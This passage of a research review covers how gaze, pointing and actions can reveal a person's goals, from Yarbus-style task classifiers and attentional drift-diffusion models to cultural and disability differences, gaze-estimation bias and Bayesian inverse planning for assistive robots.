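Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalysed the same recordings and reached 34.12 per cent accuracy. They then had 21 people look at 15 scenes, including Repin's painting, under Yarbus's seven instructions. The classifier was right 24.21 per cent of the time, against a chance level of 14.29 per cent. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, but the classifier was still wrong about two-thirds of the time with four options and about three-quarters of the time with seven.

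The results differ partly because the researchers gave their classifiers different information. An average fixation length doesn't show where someone looked or in what order. Borji and Itti added the first five fixations and a map of where fixations clustered. *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021) lists several other attempts. Kanan and colleagues reached 37.9 per cent on the photograph tasks with a method that looks for patterns across fixations. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark reached 59.64 per cent on those tasks with a hidden Markov model, which treats the viewer as moving through a sequence of unobserved states that influence where the eyes go.

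Cole and colleagues also ran their own test, using recordings of students who searched scenes, memorised them or rated how pleasant they were. They trained the same type of neural network to identify the task from either the raw stream of eye positions and pupil sizes or pictures of the same scan paths, and it was more accurate with the raw stream. This fits the idea that a still picture of a scan path, like those the human judges inspected, loses useful information about timing.

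Some tasks are also harder than others to tell apart from eye movements. Someone judging wealth and someone judging the decade may both look at the clothes and furniture. Coco and Keller thought tasks would be easier to tell apart if they made different mental demands, so they compared searching for an object, naming objects aloud and describing an object. Cole and colleagues report that Coco and Keller identified the task with 84 per cent accuracy, where chance was 33 per cent. By itself, the time before the first eye movement predicted the task better than chance.

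Some of this success may come from the experiment's design. A different group of people performed each task. The search and description groups saw an object's name before the scene appeared, while the naming group saw no such cue and had to wait 1.5 seconds before speaking. A classifier could use these differences without detecting anything about the viewer's goal.

The most recent large test, reported in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* (Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka, 2026), used Yarbus's painting again. The 144 participants, mostly students, did all seven tasks and could look for as long as they liked. The researchers divided the painting into seven regions, such as the visitor, the children and the furniture, and added up how long each person looked at each one. A classifier identified the task in 51.7 per cent of cases from the share of viewing time spent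 on each region, and in 54.4 per cent from the number of seconds.

| Experiment | What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene, Liu and Wolfe | Four tasks with photographs | 25.9% | 25% |
| Borji and Itti, same recordings | The same four tasks | 34.1% | 25% |
| Kanan and colleagues | The same four tasks | 37.9% | 25% |
| Haji-Abolhassani and Clark | The same four tasks | 59.6% | 25% |
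| Borji and Itti, new recordings | Yarbus's seven tasks, 15 scenes | 24.2% | 14.3% |
| Coco and Keller | Searching, naming and describing | 84% | 33% |
| Fačevicová and colleagues | Yarbus's seven tasks, one painting | 51.7% to 54.4% | 14.3% |

Using only one painting probably made the problem easier. When people estimated how long the visitor had been away, they spent more than half of their viewing time on him. A classifier can learn this pattern from Repin's painting, but it would be of little use for a picture without a visitor. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order. People generally looked for less time in the last task, which may partly be because they were seeing the painting for the seventh time. Poole, Kupers and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze behavior during performance of controlled tasks on natural scenes*, describe an experiment that varies the scene independently of the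 task, which should help to separate the effects of the two.

Fačevicová and colleagues warn that the length of a look can be a misleading sign of interest. On the same task, one viewer spent 8.3 seconds looking at the visitor and another spent 2.2 seconds, but the first viewer spent longer on everything. The visitor took up similar shares of their viewing time, 46.3 per cent for the first viewer and 47.5 per cent for the second. A helper that treated every long look as a strong wish would misjudge people who look slowly.

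Results can also depend on where researchers draw the boundary of an object. When viewers had to guess what the family had been doing before the visitor came in, they spent about 15 per cent of their time looking at the furniture, compared with about 50 per cent in an earlier replication by DeAngelus and Pelz. Fačevicová and colleagues suggest that the tabletop's closeness to the children may explain the gap, since a small difference in the boundary could change whether a look is counted as being at a child or at the table.

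Together, these experiments support Yarbus's claim that a task changes how people look at a scene, but they are much less useful for building a helper that infers goals from gaze. In every case the classifier chose from a short list of tasks that the experimenters had set, whereas a helper in a kitchen would have no such list of the cook's possible goals. A classifier that is right half the time on seven tasks does much better than guessing, but its output would still be a poor basis for acting on someone's behalf.

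### Looking and choosing

Shimojo and colleagues (2003) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. At first people looked at both faces fairly equally, but shortly before answering they looked more and more at the face they were about to choose. Psychologists call this the gaze cascade. People also tend to choose the option they looked at last.

A common measure is the share of looking time that each option receives. In an example from *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, a person looks at the left symbol for 260, 136 and 180 milliseconds and at the right symbol for 224. The left symbol's share is 576 out of 800 milliseconds, or 72 per cent. The longer people look at an option relative to the alternative, the more likely they are to choose it.

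It's natural to conclude that people look at what they already like. But looking at something may also make a person more likely to choose it. Krajbich and colleagues (2010) proposed a model in which this happens, the attentional drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence, E, which starts at zero. The person chooses the left item if E reaches an upper limit and the right item if it reaches a lower one. At each small step in time, E changes according to where the person is looking:

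Looking left: change in E = d(L − θR) + noise

Looking right: change in E = d(θL − R) + noise

L and R are the values of the two items to the person, and d sets how fast evidence builds up. The noise varies randomly at every step, so the same person can choose differently on another occasion. The important number is θ (theta), which lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of the item the person is not looking at. If θ is 1, it makes no difference where the person looks, and if it is 0, the value of an item counts as zero whenever they are looking at the other one.

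Suppose someone values crisps, on the left, at 6 and chocolate, on the right, at 5. Let θ be 0.3 and d be 1, and ignore the noise. Each step spent looking at the crisps adds 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 to E. Each step spent looking at the chocolate changes E by 0.3 × 6 − 5 = −3.2. If the person looks at each for five steps, E ends at 6.5, which favours the crisps. If they look at the crisps for four steps and the chocolate for six, E ends at −1.2, which slightly favours the chocolate, even though they still value the crisps more.

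In this model, gaze can tip a close decision but is unlikely to overturn a strong preference. If the chocolate is worth only 1, looking at the crisps moves the total towards the crisps by 5.7 per step, and looking at the chocolate still moves it towards the crisps by 0.8.

The model also produces a gaze cascade without assuming that people's eyes are drawn to their emerging favourite. Evidence tends to move towards the item a person is looking at, so it is more likely to reach that item's limit during the look, and the final look tends to match the choice. Krajbich and colleagues found that people did not look longer at foods they had separately rated more highly, which counts against the simple idea that liking drives looking, at least in their experiment.

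Another possible explanation for the final look is that a person makes up their mind, then looks at the chosen item while preparing to press the button. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* studies this kind of attention and examines predictions that could help test models like Krajbich's. One prediction follows from the equations above. Switching gaze from the right item to the left changes the movement of E by d(1 − θ)(L + R), which grows with the combined value of the two items. So if attention multiplies value, where a person looks near the end should predict the choice better when both options are attractive.

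To find out whether gaze affects choice, researchers need to intervene. Pärnamets and colleagues (2015) did this with moral questions, such as whether murder is sometimes justifiable. People saw two possible answers on a screen, and a computer secretly picked one at random as the target. Once the person had looked at the target for long enough, the computer interrupted and asked for a decision. People chose the target about 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

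This experiment controlled when people had to answer, but not where they looked. Suppose a person's opinion wavers and they look at whichever option they currently favor. Asking for an answer while they look at the target will often catch them when they favor it, even if looking has no effect on their opinion. The result shows that the timing of a question can change the answer, but does not by itself show that looking creates a preference.

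Newell and Le Pelley (2018) used a similar method and did not find the effect for complex moral judgments. They did find a small effect on a visual judgment when the display contained no information that favoured either answer. One possible explanation is that gaze mainly affects close decisions, and many people already have firm views on moral questions. Another is that the original effect was smaller than it first appeared. The two experiments do not settle which explanation is right, but together they are weak evidence that a computer can steer people's moral views by watching their eyes.

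A similar method has changed how people value gambles. *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* reports two experiments that prompted people to choose after they had looked at either a safe or a risky option. When the timing favoured the safe option, people valued a certain 100 points the same as a 50 per cent chance of 283 points. When it favoured the risky option, they valued the 100 points the same as a 50 per cent chance of 266. The effect was modest compared with people's general dislike of risk. A 50 per cent chance of 200 points averages 100 points, so people wanted at least 66 extra points to take the gamble with either timing.

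The average effect across many experiments is also small. *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2020) combined 18 published and unpublished articles in which researchers manipulated attention during a decision. People chose the option the manipulation favoured 53.32 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The size of the effect depended partly on the method of manipulation, and the evidence is "mixed and highly contended", according to the journal version (2022). So most of the link between looking and choosing in ordinary decisions probably has another source, such as people looking at what they are already inclined to pick.

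Even if the effect is small, a system that offers an item as soon as a person looks at it may have more offers accepted than if it waited a few seconds, and so seem to infer preferences better than it does. The system may also be partly changing what the person chooses.

Yang and Bhatia, in *Dynamic attribute activation explains gaze biases in choice*, explain how looking could have this effect. In three studies, they tracked the eye movements of people thinking aloud about a choice. Their evidence suggests that looking at an option brings its qualities to mind, which then influences the preference. A cook who glances at the paprika might remember its smoky taste and only then begin to want it. If a helper tried to infer what the cook wanted when the glance began, it would be looking for a preference the cook did not yet have.

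## How the cues differ between groups of people

A helper fitted to one group can misread another group whose cues are noisier or consistently different. Noisy cues require more evidence or more caution. Suppose a cook with a hand tremor points at the paprika, and each reading of the finger's position is typically off by 4 centimetres, to one side or the other. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 readings cuts the typical error to about 1 centimetre. But if another cook's finger always lines up 4 centimetres to the left of the intended jar, averaging makes the estimate settle more firmly on the wrong jar, and the helper needs a different model of how that cook points.

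### Gaze following in different cultures

Most research on how children read gaze comes from well-off Western communities. In *A universal of human social cognition*, Bohn, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested 1,377 children aged 2 to 10 in 17 communities across 14 countries. Each child played a tablet game in which a cartoon character watched a balloon fall behind a hedge. The child could see the character's eyes but not the balloon, and had to touch the spot where it had landed.

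Bohn and colleagues assumed that children imagine a line running from the centre of the character's eye through the pupil. The centre is hidden, so the direction of the line is uncertain. They compare this uncertainty to a torch beam, which lights a small patch when pointed straight down but a wider one when tilted. Children who read gaze this way should make bigger errors when the balloon lands further to the side.

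Children made bigger errors at the edges of the screen across the 17 communities, although in the community with the weakest pattern, the range of plausible values for the effect just included zero. Children who ignored the eyes and either always touched the middle of the screen or touched at random would also make bigger errors at the edges. However, the gaze model fitted the data far better than either explanation in every community.

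Accuracy varied between communities, but much more between individuals. The results suggest that the children all used the same process, with different amounts of noise. Some of the variation may also have had little to do with gaze, since children with access to a touchscreen were more accurate and the communities with the least access had the lowest average scores. Access ranged from none of the children in two communities in the Republic of the Congo to all of them in Malatya, Türkiye.

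Infants also seem to follow gaze to a similar degree in very different places. Gredebäck, Astor and colleagues (2025), in *Infant Gaze Following Is Stable Across Markedly Different Cultures*, showed videos to 809 nine-month-olds in Sweden, Bhutan, Zimbabwe and a refugee camp in Uganda. In each video, an adult turned their head and eyes towards one of two toys. When infants looked from the adult's face to a toy, they looked at the correct one about 62 per cent of the time, with little difference between countries.

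*Look past the cooperative eye hypothesis* accepts that people in different cultures share the basics of gaze following, but argues that there is still no compelling evidence that gaze is equally important everywhere for referring to things. These experiments test how children read somebody else's eyes, whereas a helper needs to know where its users look when they want something. The cartoon character always looked at the balloon, but a guest who wants the last biscuit may not look at it because they think staring is rude.

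### Pointing with the nose

Cultural differences in pointing are easier to see. *The Preference for Pointing With the Hand Is Not Universal* (Cooperrider, Slotta and Núñez, 2018) compared Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea with American undergraduates. An earlier conference paper, *The Protean Pointing Gesture* (Cooperrider, Núñez and Slotta, 2014), gives the detailed figures. Sixteen people from each group sat with their hands free and told a partner how to arrange objects on five cloth squares.

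| Form of pointing | US participants (496 gestures) | Yupno participants (598 gestures) |
|---|---|---|
| Index finger | 91% | 39% |
| Other hand shape | 7% | 1% |
| Head | 2% | 17% |
| Nose | 0% | 42% |

To point with the nose, a Yupno speaker scrunches the muscles around the nose and brow while moving the head towards the target. The eyes show the direction. A system that looked only for hands would miss about six in ten of the Yupno gestures, though some of these accompanied a hand gesture that it could have caught. The system would have to learn the new gesture, because making it more cautious would not solve the problem. It would also have to learn when a scrunched nose isn't pointing, because the Yupno use the same expression for other purposes.

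A system could not predict which form of pointing someone will use just from knowing that they are Yupno, because 14 of the 16 Yupno participants also pointed with their hands, and five preferred to. A few participants said that nose- and head-pointing help hide what they are talking about from people who might overhear. An assistant that recognised such a gesture and then named the object aloud would defeat that purpose.

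Pointing can also vary within a single country. Cooperrider and Mesh (2020) write in *Pointing in gesture and sign* that speakers and signers use pointing in partly different ways.

### Autism

On average, autistic people look at faces and eyes somewhat less than other people do. *Eye-Tracking as a Screening Tool in the Early Diagnosis of Autism* (Tecar, Chiperi and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies of infants and toddlers and found a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations in how long they looked at social things such as faces, though it notes that some studies did not find this difference. In *Oxytocin increases eye contact during a real-time, naturalistic social interaction*, 32 autistic men who had taken a placebo looked at the other person's eyes less often than 34 non-autistic men did, also by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

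In *Atypical gaze patterns in autistic adults* (Keles, Kliemann and colleagues, 2022), 48 autistic and 105 non-autistic adults watched two episodes of the sitcom *The Office*. During the first episode, the autistic adults looked at eyes for an average of 52 per cent of their viewing time, and the non-autistic adults for 60 per cent. The standard deviation was about 13 percentage points in each group, so the groups overlapped a lot. If viewing times followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the autistic adults looked at eyes more than the average non-autistic adult did.

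Keles and colleagues also found that autistic people's gaze was no noisier than other people's. People who looked at faces relatively little in one episode tended to do the same in the other, and this tendency was equally strong in both groups. A program that tried to match each person's gaze across the two episodes succeeded for 17 of the 48 autistic adults and 31 of the 105 others. Guessing would rarely have matched more than three in either group.

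However, their gaze did not clearly show who was autistic. The autistic adults differed so much from one another that the non-autistic adults' gaze was closer to the autistic group's average pattern than the autistic adults' own gaze was. So replacing a standard gaze model with a single "autistic" one would probably work badly. A model that learns each user's habits looks more promising, because these habits were stable, at least in adults with normal-range IQs who were watching television.

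Studies disagree on whether autistic children follow gaze as accurately as other children. Falck-Ytter, Thorup and Bölte (2014), in *Lack of Processing Bias for the Objects Other People Attend to*, found that autistic three-year-olds with low intellectual ability followed gaze accurately, but their first look at the object was shorter than other children's. *Eye-tracking correlates of response to joint attention in preschool children with autism* lists one experiment that found no difference in accuracy and others in which autistic children were less accurate.

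Some of the disagreement may depend on which cue the adult gives. Thorup, Nyström and colleagues (2016), in *Altered gaze following during live interaction in infants at risk for autism*, tested 10-month-olds with a family history of autism. According to *Visual Attention in Joint Attention Bids*, these infants followed an adult who turned both head and eyes, but not one who moved only the eyes. Infants without the family history followed the adult in either case. Many children with an autistic sibling are not autistic themselves, so this finding is only indirect evidence about autism. It suggests that a robot with moving eyes might be easier to follow if it turned its head too.

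A common objection to this research is that it usually takes the non-autistic group as the standard and describes departures from it as impairments. The three-year-olds who looked away from the object sooner may have been missing a chance to learn, or may not have cared what a stranger found interesting. Older participants could explain why they look where they do, but researchers seldom ask. *Variations in the Appearance and Interpretation of Interpersonal Eye Contact*, a review covering several psychiatric diagnoses, found that none of the studies investigated why participants made eye contact the way they did. Bohn and colleagues note that people can also share attention through touch, posture or voice.

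The objection is persuasive about how researchers interpret the differences, but the average differences remain. It also matters for design. A helper that ignores a pointing gesture unless the user first makes eye contact will ignore some autistic users more often, even when their gestures are clear. The sensible remedy is to change that rule. None of these experiments shows that an autistic cook's glance at a jar is a worse guide to what the cook wants.

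### Motor and visual impairments

Tremor mostly adds noise to pointing, so a system can often compensate by collecting data for longer. Involuntary eye movements are harder to handle. In nystagmus, the eyes repeatedly drift or jerk even when the person is trying to look at one thing. Software that detects fixations by slow eye movement may break a single look into fragments or miss it.

People who have lost their central vision, for example through macular degeneration, often look slightly to one side of an object so that its image falls on a healthier part of the retina. An eye tracker set up for ordinary central vision could consistently pick a neighbouring object instead. Calibrating the tracker to that person might correct the error, provided they always look to the same side by the same amount.

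Assistive robots for people with impairments like these are often tested on people without impairments. Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023), in *Physically Assistive Robots*, reviewed 87 papers with user studies of robots for disabled or older people. Half of the papers included no disabled participants. Most evaluations near the end of development involved only non-disabled people, some of whom wore blindfolds or braces to simulate a disability. Nanavati and colleagues warn against generalising from such tests. People who have lived with low vision for years may have learned to look and reach differently from a sighted person who has worn a blindfold for half an hour.

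Nanavati, Srinivasa and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, attribute the low participation to difficulties with recruitment and transport, among other things. Remote testing can help. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) reports a study in which people with profound motor impairments operated a robot from a distance. It recruited more of them than was usual in this field, where many studies had only one or a few.

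In human-robot interaction research more broadly, readers often cannot tell whether disabled people took part. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) found that only 18.1 per cent of the studies it reviewed reported participants' disability status. Thirteen studies deliberately excluded people with certain disabilities or forms of neurodivergence.

### Unequal errors in eye tracking

Even if two people look at a jar in the same way, an eye tracker may record their gaze differently. *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* discusses three common measures of data quality. Accuracy is how close the recorded gaze is to the true gaze, precision is how little the recorded gaze scatters, and data loss is the share of measurements that are missing or invalid. Poor accuracy can shift all of a person's recorded gaze towards the wrong objects, and poor precision makes it harder to tell which of two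 neighbouring objects the person is looking at.

*Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* reports that contact lenses, small pupils and downward-pointing eyelashes reduce eye-tracking accuracy, while glasses reduce precision. Narrow eyes reduce both. Infrared trackers are less precise for blue eyes than for brown eyes. *The Effect of Real-time Headbox Adjustments on Data Quality* reports that drooping eyelids, narrow eyes and reflections from glasses or contact lenses can make the tracker lose the eye.

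An eye tracker can be equally accurate on average for two groups but lose more data from one of them. In *No Effects of Auditory and Visual White Noise on Oculomotor Control*, children with and without ADHD did not differ significantly in accuracy or precision, but did differ in data loss. Keles and colleagues excluded 9 of the 58 autistic adults who watched both episodes, but only 2 of the 108 others, because more than half of their gaze data was missing for at least one episode. Researchers can exclude such people from an analysis, but a company selling an assistive device needs it to work for them because they are its customers.

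Researchers have often found that systems for recognising faces and facial expressions work less well for some groups than others, but they have rarely checked this for gaze estimation. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) say that their paper, *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, is the first extensive evaluation of this problem in systems that estimate gaze from ordinary camera images. They trained five models on the Gaze360 dataset and compared the average errors, in degrees, for three ethnic groups.

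| Model | Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| MCGaze | 10.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| PureGaze | 10.7 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| GazeTR | 10.2 | 11.4 | 11.7 |

All five models made their largest errors for the group labelled Afro-American. Differences between men and women were generally smaller. On a second dataset, which the models had not trained on, CrossGaze's error was 16.8 degrees for Caucasian people and 21.2 degrees for Afro-American people. But the models were not accurate for anyone. On a shelf two metres away, an error of 10 degrees is about 35 centimetres, enough to make it unclear which of several jars a person is looking at.

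Gaze360 has about nine times as many images of Caucasian people as of Afro-American people, but rebalancing the data did not reliably narrow the gap in accuracy between the two groups. Repeating images from the smaller groups widened CrossGaze's gap from 0.8 to 1.5 degrees. Another rebalancing method cut PureGaze's gap from 1.5 to 0.7 degrees, partly by making the model less accurate for Caucasian people. Akgül and colleagues suggest that giving an image more weight adds no useful information if poor lighting or low contrast hides the eye.

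One weakness of the evaluation is that software assigned the ethnic labels from people's faces, although a human annotator then checked them. The statistical tests also treated images of the same person as independent, which exaggerates how certain the differences are. Akgül and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction, so it is unclear whether personal calibration, which could correct a constant offset but not scatter, would reduce the larger errors.

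## Formal models that treat cues as evidence about goals

A helper can use Bayes' rule to update a prior belief about a person's goal after seeing a cue, but only if the helper knows how likely the cue is under each possible goal. Formal models of goal inference supply these likelihoods, usually by assuming that people act more or less sensibly to get what they want. Most disputes about the models concern that assumption.

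### Running a plan backwards

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer sees what someone did and has to work back to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express this as:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The term on the left is the posterior, the belief after seeing the actions. The last term is the prior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal on a list, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

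The middle term is the likelihood. Baker and colleagues assume that people tend to choose the action that best serves their goal, but not every time:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action for the goal) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available actions

Here exp is the exponential function, and an action is worth more if it leads to the goal with less effort. The number β (beta) sets how consistent the person is. They choose at random when β is 0 and almost always pick the best action when β is very large. Researchers call a person who chooses this way noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

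Suppose a cook stands two steps to the right of the spice shelf and two steps to the left of the fridge, and each step costs 1. If the cook wants paprika, stepping left has a value of −2, because the whole trip takes two steps. Stepping right has a value of −4, because it adds a step out and a step back. If the cook wants milk, the values are reversed. With β at 1, a cook who wants paprika steps left 88 per cent of the time, and one who wants milk does so 12 per cent of the time. An observer who thought the two goals equally likely should therefore be 88 per cent sure of paprika after seeing a step left. With β at 0.25, the observer should be only 62 per cent sure, and with β at 3, more than 99 per cent. The observer's confidence therefore depends heavily on β, which describes the cook and can't be seen.

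Baker and colleagues compared models of this kind with human judgement. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely it was to be heading for each. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached faster through the gap. The model makes the same inference because the likelihood of an action depends on what other actions were possible.

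The most successful model allowed the dot to change its goal on the way. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, but the correlation was 0.96 for a simple rule based only on the dot's latest movement. Their predictions differed mainly when the latest movement was ambiguous but the earlier route was not. The experiment is good evidence that the model roughly describes how people reason about dots in mazes. It doesn't test whether people or the model can discover a real person's goal, and the participants knew the possible goals in advance.

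These models assumed that the dot could see the whole maze. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version that bases the cost of each action on where the person believes things are. A cook who thinks the paprika is in the cupboard will walk there, and an observer who ignores that belief may conclude that the cook wants something else. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of model by proposing which beliefs, goals and other mental states to include, then adjusting the model as needed.

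### Adding gaze

Gaze can enter the calculation as another likelihood:

P(goal | actions, gaze) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(gaze | goal)

Multiplying the terms in this way assumes that gaze and actions are conditionally independent, which means that for someone who already knew the goal, the gaze would say nothing more about the actions. The gaze term itself has two parts:

P(gaze | goal) = the sum, over all objects, of P(gaze | object) × P(object | goal)

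The first part, measurement, describes where the tracker is likely to place the gaze when someone looks at a given object. *Learning Multimodal Confidence for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) uses a bell curve centred on the measured fixation point. The curve is narrower horizontally (variance 0.01) than vertically (0.1) because the tracker was more accurate horizontally. In that system's units, an object 0.3 to one side of the fixation point scores about 1 per cent of what an object at the point would score, while an object 0.3 above it scores 64 per cent. Such a system could distinguish two jars side by side much more easily than two jars on different shelves.

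The second part is how often someone with a given goal looks at a given object. Better eye tracking does not help with this. If two goals prompt the same looks, such as reordering a spice and finding a substitute, this term cancels out when the two goals are compared.

Gaze can add useful information to actions. *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019) reports that gaze improved a robot's inferences from human demonstrations. The robot used a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates from a person's behaviour how much they want each outcome (their reward function). *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines gaze with the direction in which an operator steers a robot. It counts only fixations, which are periods of at least 100 milliseconds when the gaze moves slower than 30 degrees per second.

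### Counting fixations

A single fixation is usually weak evidence, but many fixations together can be strong evidence if they are independent given the goal. Suppose a helper is comparing two goals that start out equally likely, and each fixation on the paprika is 1.5 times as likely under the first goal as under the second. If the fixations are independent given the goal, the helper can multiply the ratios. Ten fixations then give odds of 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, for the first goal, a probability of about 98 per cent.

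Suppose the cook looked over at the paprika twice, and each visit produced five fixations because the label was hard to read. Once the cook had started reading, the other four fixations in each visit would have happened regardless of the goal, so only the two visits count as evidence. The odds are then 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of about 69 per cent.

| Independent pieces of evidence | Odds for the first goal | Probability |
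|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

A system that counted all ten fixations would put its error rate in such cases at about 1 in 60, but the actual rate would be nearly 1 in 3. This would happen even if its estimate for a single fixation were accurate. The error would also vary with the speed threshold the software uses to identify fixations.

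One remedy is to treat each visit to an object as a single piece of evidence. Another is to reduce the weight of each fixation until the system's confidence matches its accuracy on real data. In this example, ten fixations carry only as much evidence as two independent ones, so each should count for a fifth of its original weight. The right reduction will differ between people and tasks, since someone reading labels produces more redundant fixations than someone scanning the shelf.

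### When the true goal is not on the list

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1, even if the true goal is not among them. Suppose a helper's list contains only "reorder the paprika" and "make tea", but the cook is planning to clean the shelf. Each look independently has a 3 per cent chance of landing on the paprika jar if the cook wants to reorder paprika, 2 per cent if the cook wants tea, and 60 per cent if the cook plans to clean the shelf.

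The ratio between the two listed goals is again 1.5 to 1, so after ten looks at the jar the helper is 98 per cent sure that the cook wants to reorder. This time the looks are independent and the arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is still wrong, and more looks would only make the helper more confident in it. The 98 per cent means only that reordering explains the looks much better than tea does, which can be true even if reordering explains them poorly.

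If the list had included cleaning the shelf, with a prior of 1 per cent, that goal would have reached about 85 per cent after two looks. The helper discarded the evidence for that goal when it divided by the total. Before the division, the total was tiny because ten looks at one jar were very unlikely under either listed goal. Some methods of detecting a missing goal look for warning signs like this.

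A system that estimates β as well as the goal may conclude that the cook is behaving erratically when its list of possible goals is too short. Baker and colleagues saw a similar effect with a model that allowed only one fixed goal. The model could explain detours only as noise, so it fitted people's ratings best with a low β.

In most kitchens, it is impossible to list every goal in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses cues in the situation to propose candidates from very large or infinite sets of goals, then tests those candidates with Bayesian inference. This makes long lists manageable, but the true goal still has to be among the candidates. Another option is to add a catch-all "something else" goal, but the modeler then has to decide how likely each glance is when the cook wants something not on the list.

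### Is a glance a choice?

People reveal what they want in many ways besides walking towards it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single recipe for interpreting them all. The recipe treats each piece of behaviour as a choice and requires two things. One is the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit. The other is a grounding function, which translates each option into something the robot could do, so that it has a reward. The probability of the person's choice then has the same form as before:

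P(choice | reward) = exp(β × reward of what the choice stands for) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all the options

For example, a person can press a robot's off button or do nothing. Pressing it means the robot stops where it is, and doing nothing means it carries on, so if the person presses the button, the robot can infer that they preferred it to stop. Jeon and colleagues apply this approach to spoken instructions, physical corrections and even the state of a room, since a pristine carpet suggests that people have avoided walking on it. They distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information they reveal unintentionally.

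A glance doesn't fit the recipe well. The options might be all the places where the cook could have looked, but it's unclear what looking at the paprika stands for. If it stands for "bring me the paprika", the model treats every glance as a request, when the cook is often looking to find something out, such as whether the jar is empty. The reward then comes from what the cook learns and does next, which may not involve the robot. And if the cook's eyes jump to a jar because it rattles, the cook has hardly chosen to look at it. Jeon and colleagues accept that their recipe won't suit every kind of behaviour.

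They also warn that an observer can get an implicit set of options wrong. Suppose looking at the wanted jar is worth 1 to the cook, looking at another jar is worth 0, and β is 1. If paprika and cumin are both in view, a look at the paprika is about 2.7 times as likely from a cook who wants paprika as from one who wants cumin. If an open cupboard door hides the cumin, the cook can't look at it, so a look at the paprika is no evidence either way. An observer using a camera mounted slightly above the cook's eyes might see both jars and wrongly treat the look as evidence that the cook wants paprika.

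This approach also has a consequence that Jeon and colleagues call meta-choice. When people can communicate in several ways, the way they choose is itself informative. If a cook could easily have pointed at the jar but only glanced at it, that is some evidence that the cook doesn't want anything done. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the cook knew anyone was watching.

### Assistance games

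In ordinary inverse planning, the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the person and the robot as two players on the same side. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over possible rewards and learns from what the person does. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), an earlier version by Fern and colleagues was called "hidden-goal MDPs", and the models are now called assistance games.

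The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot that then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person values staples very slightly more.

A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02 in total, rather than one of each item, worth 1. A robot that expected people to act this way would conclude from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. If every such value were equally likely, its average estimate would be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person, when 50 of each item would have been worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, because this loses only 0.02 now and leads the robot to make 50 of each later, which is worth 4.1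 more than the 90 staples.

If both players choose their best strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples (two from the person and 90 from the robot) are worth exactly as much as 51 of each. Making one of each now signals "I want a mixture", but only because the robot interprets it that way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person showing a robot which parts of a grid were valuable. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator visited more than one good area. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found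 a similar advantage in a simulated cooking task, where the person chose actions partly to show the robot which recipe they had in mind.

All these people were simulated, and they knew how the robot would interpret them. A real cook may not know how a helper interprets a glance, or even that it does so. *AssistanceZero* notes that earlier games usually had about ten possible goals or fewer, and increases the number to about 10⁴⁰⁰. This makes the true goal much less likely to be missing, provided that the designers' way of describing goals can express what the cook wants.

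### Pointing as help

Pointing can change what someone does without showing them anything new. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two hunters in a forest. The younger one has already seen a broken stick and thought nothing of it. When the older one points at it, the younger one realises it is a trace of their prey.

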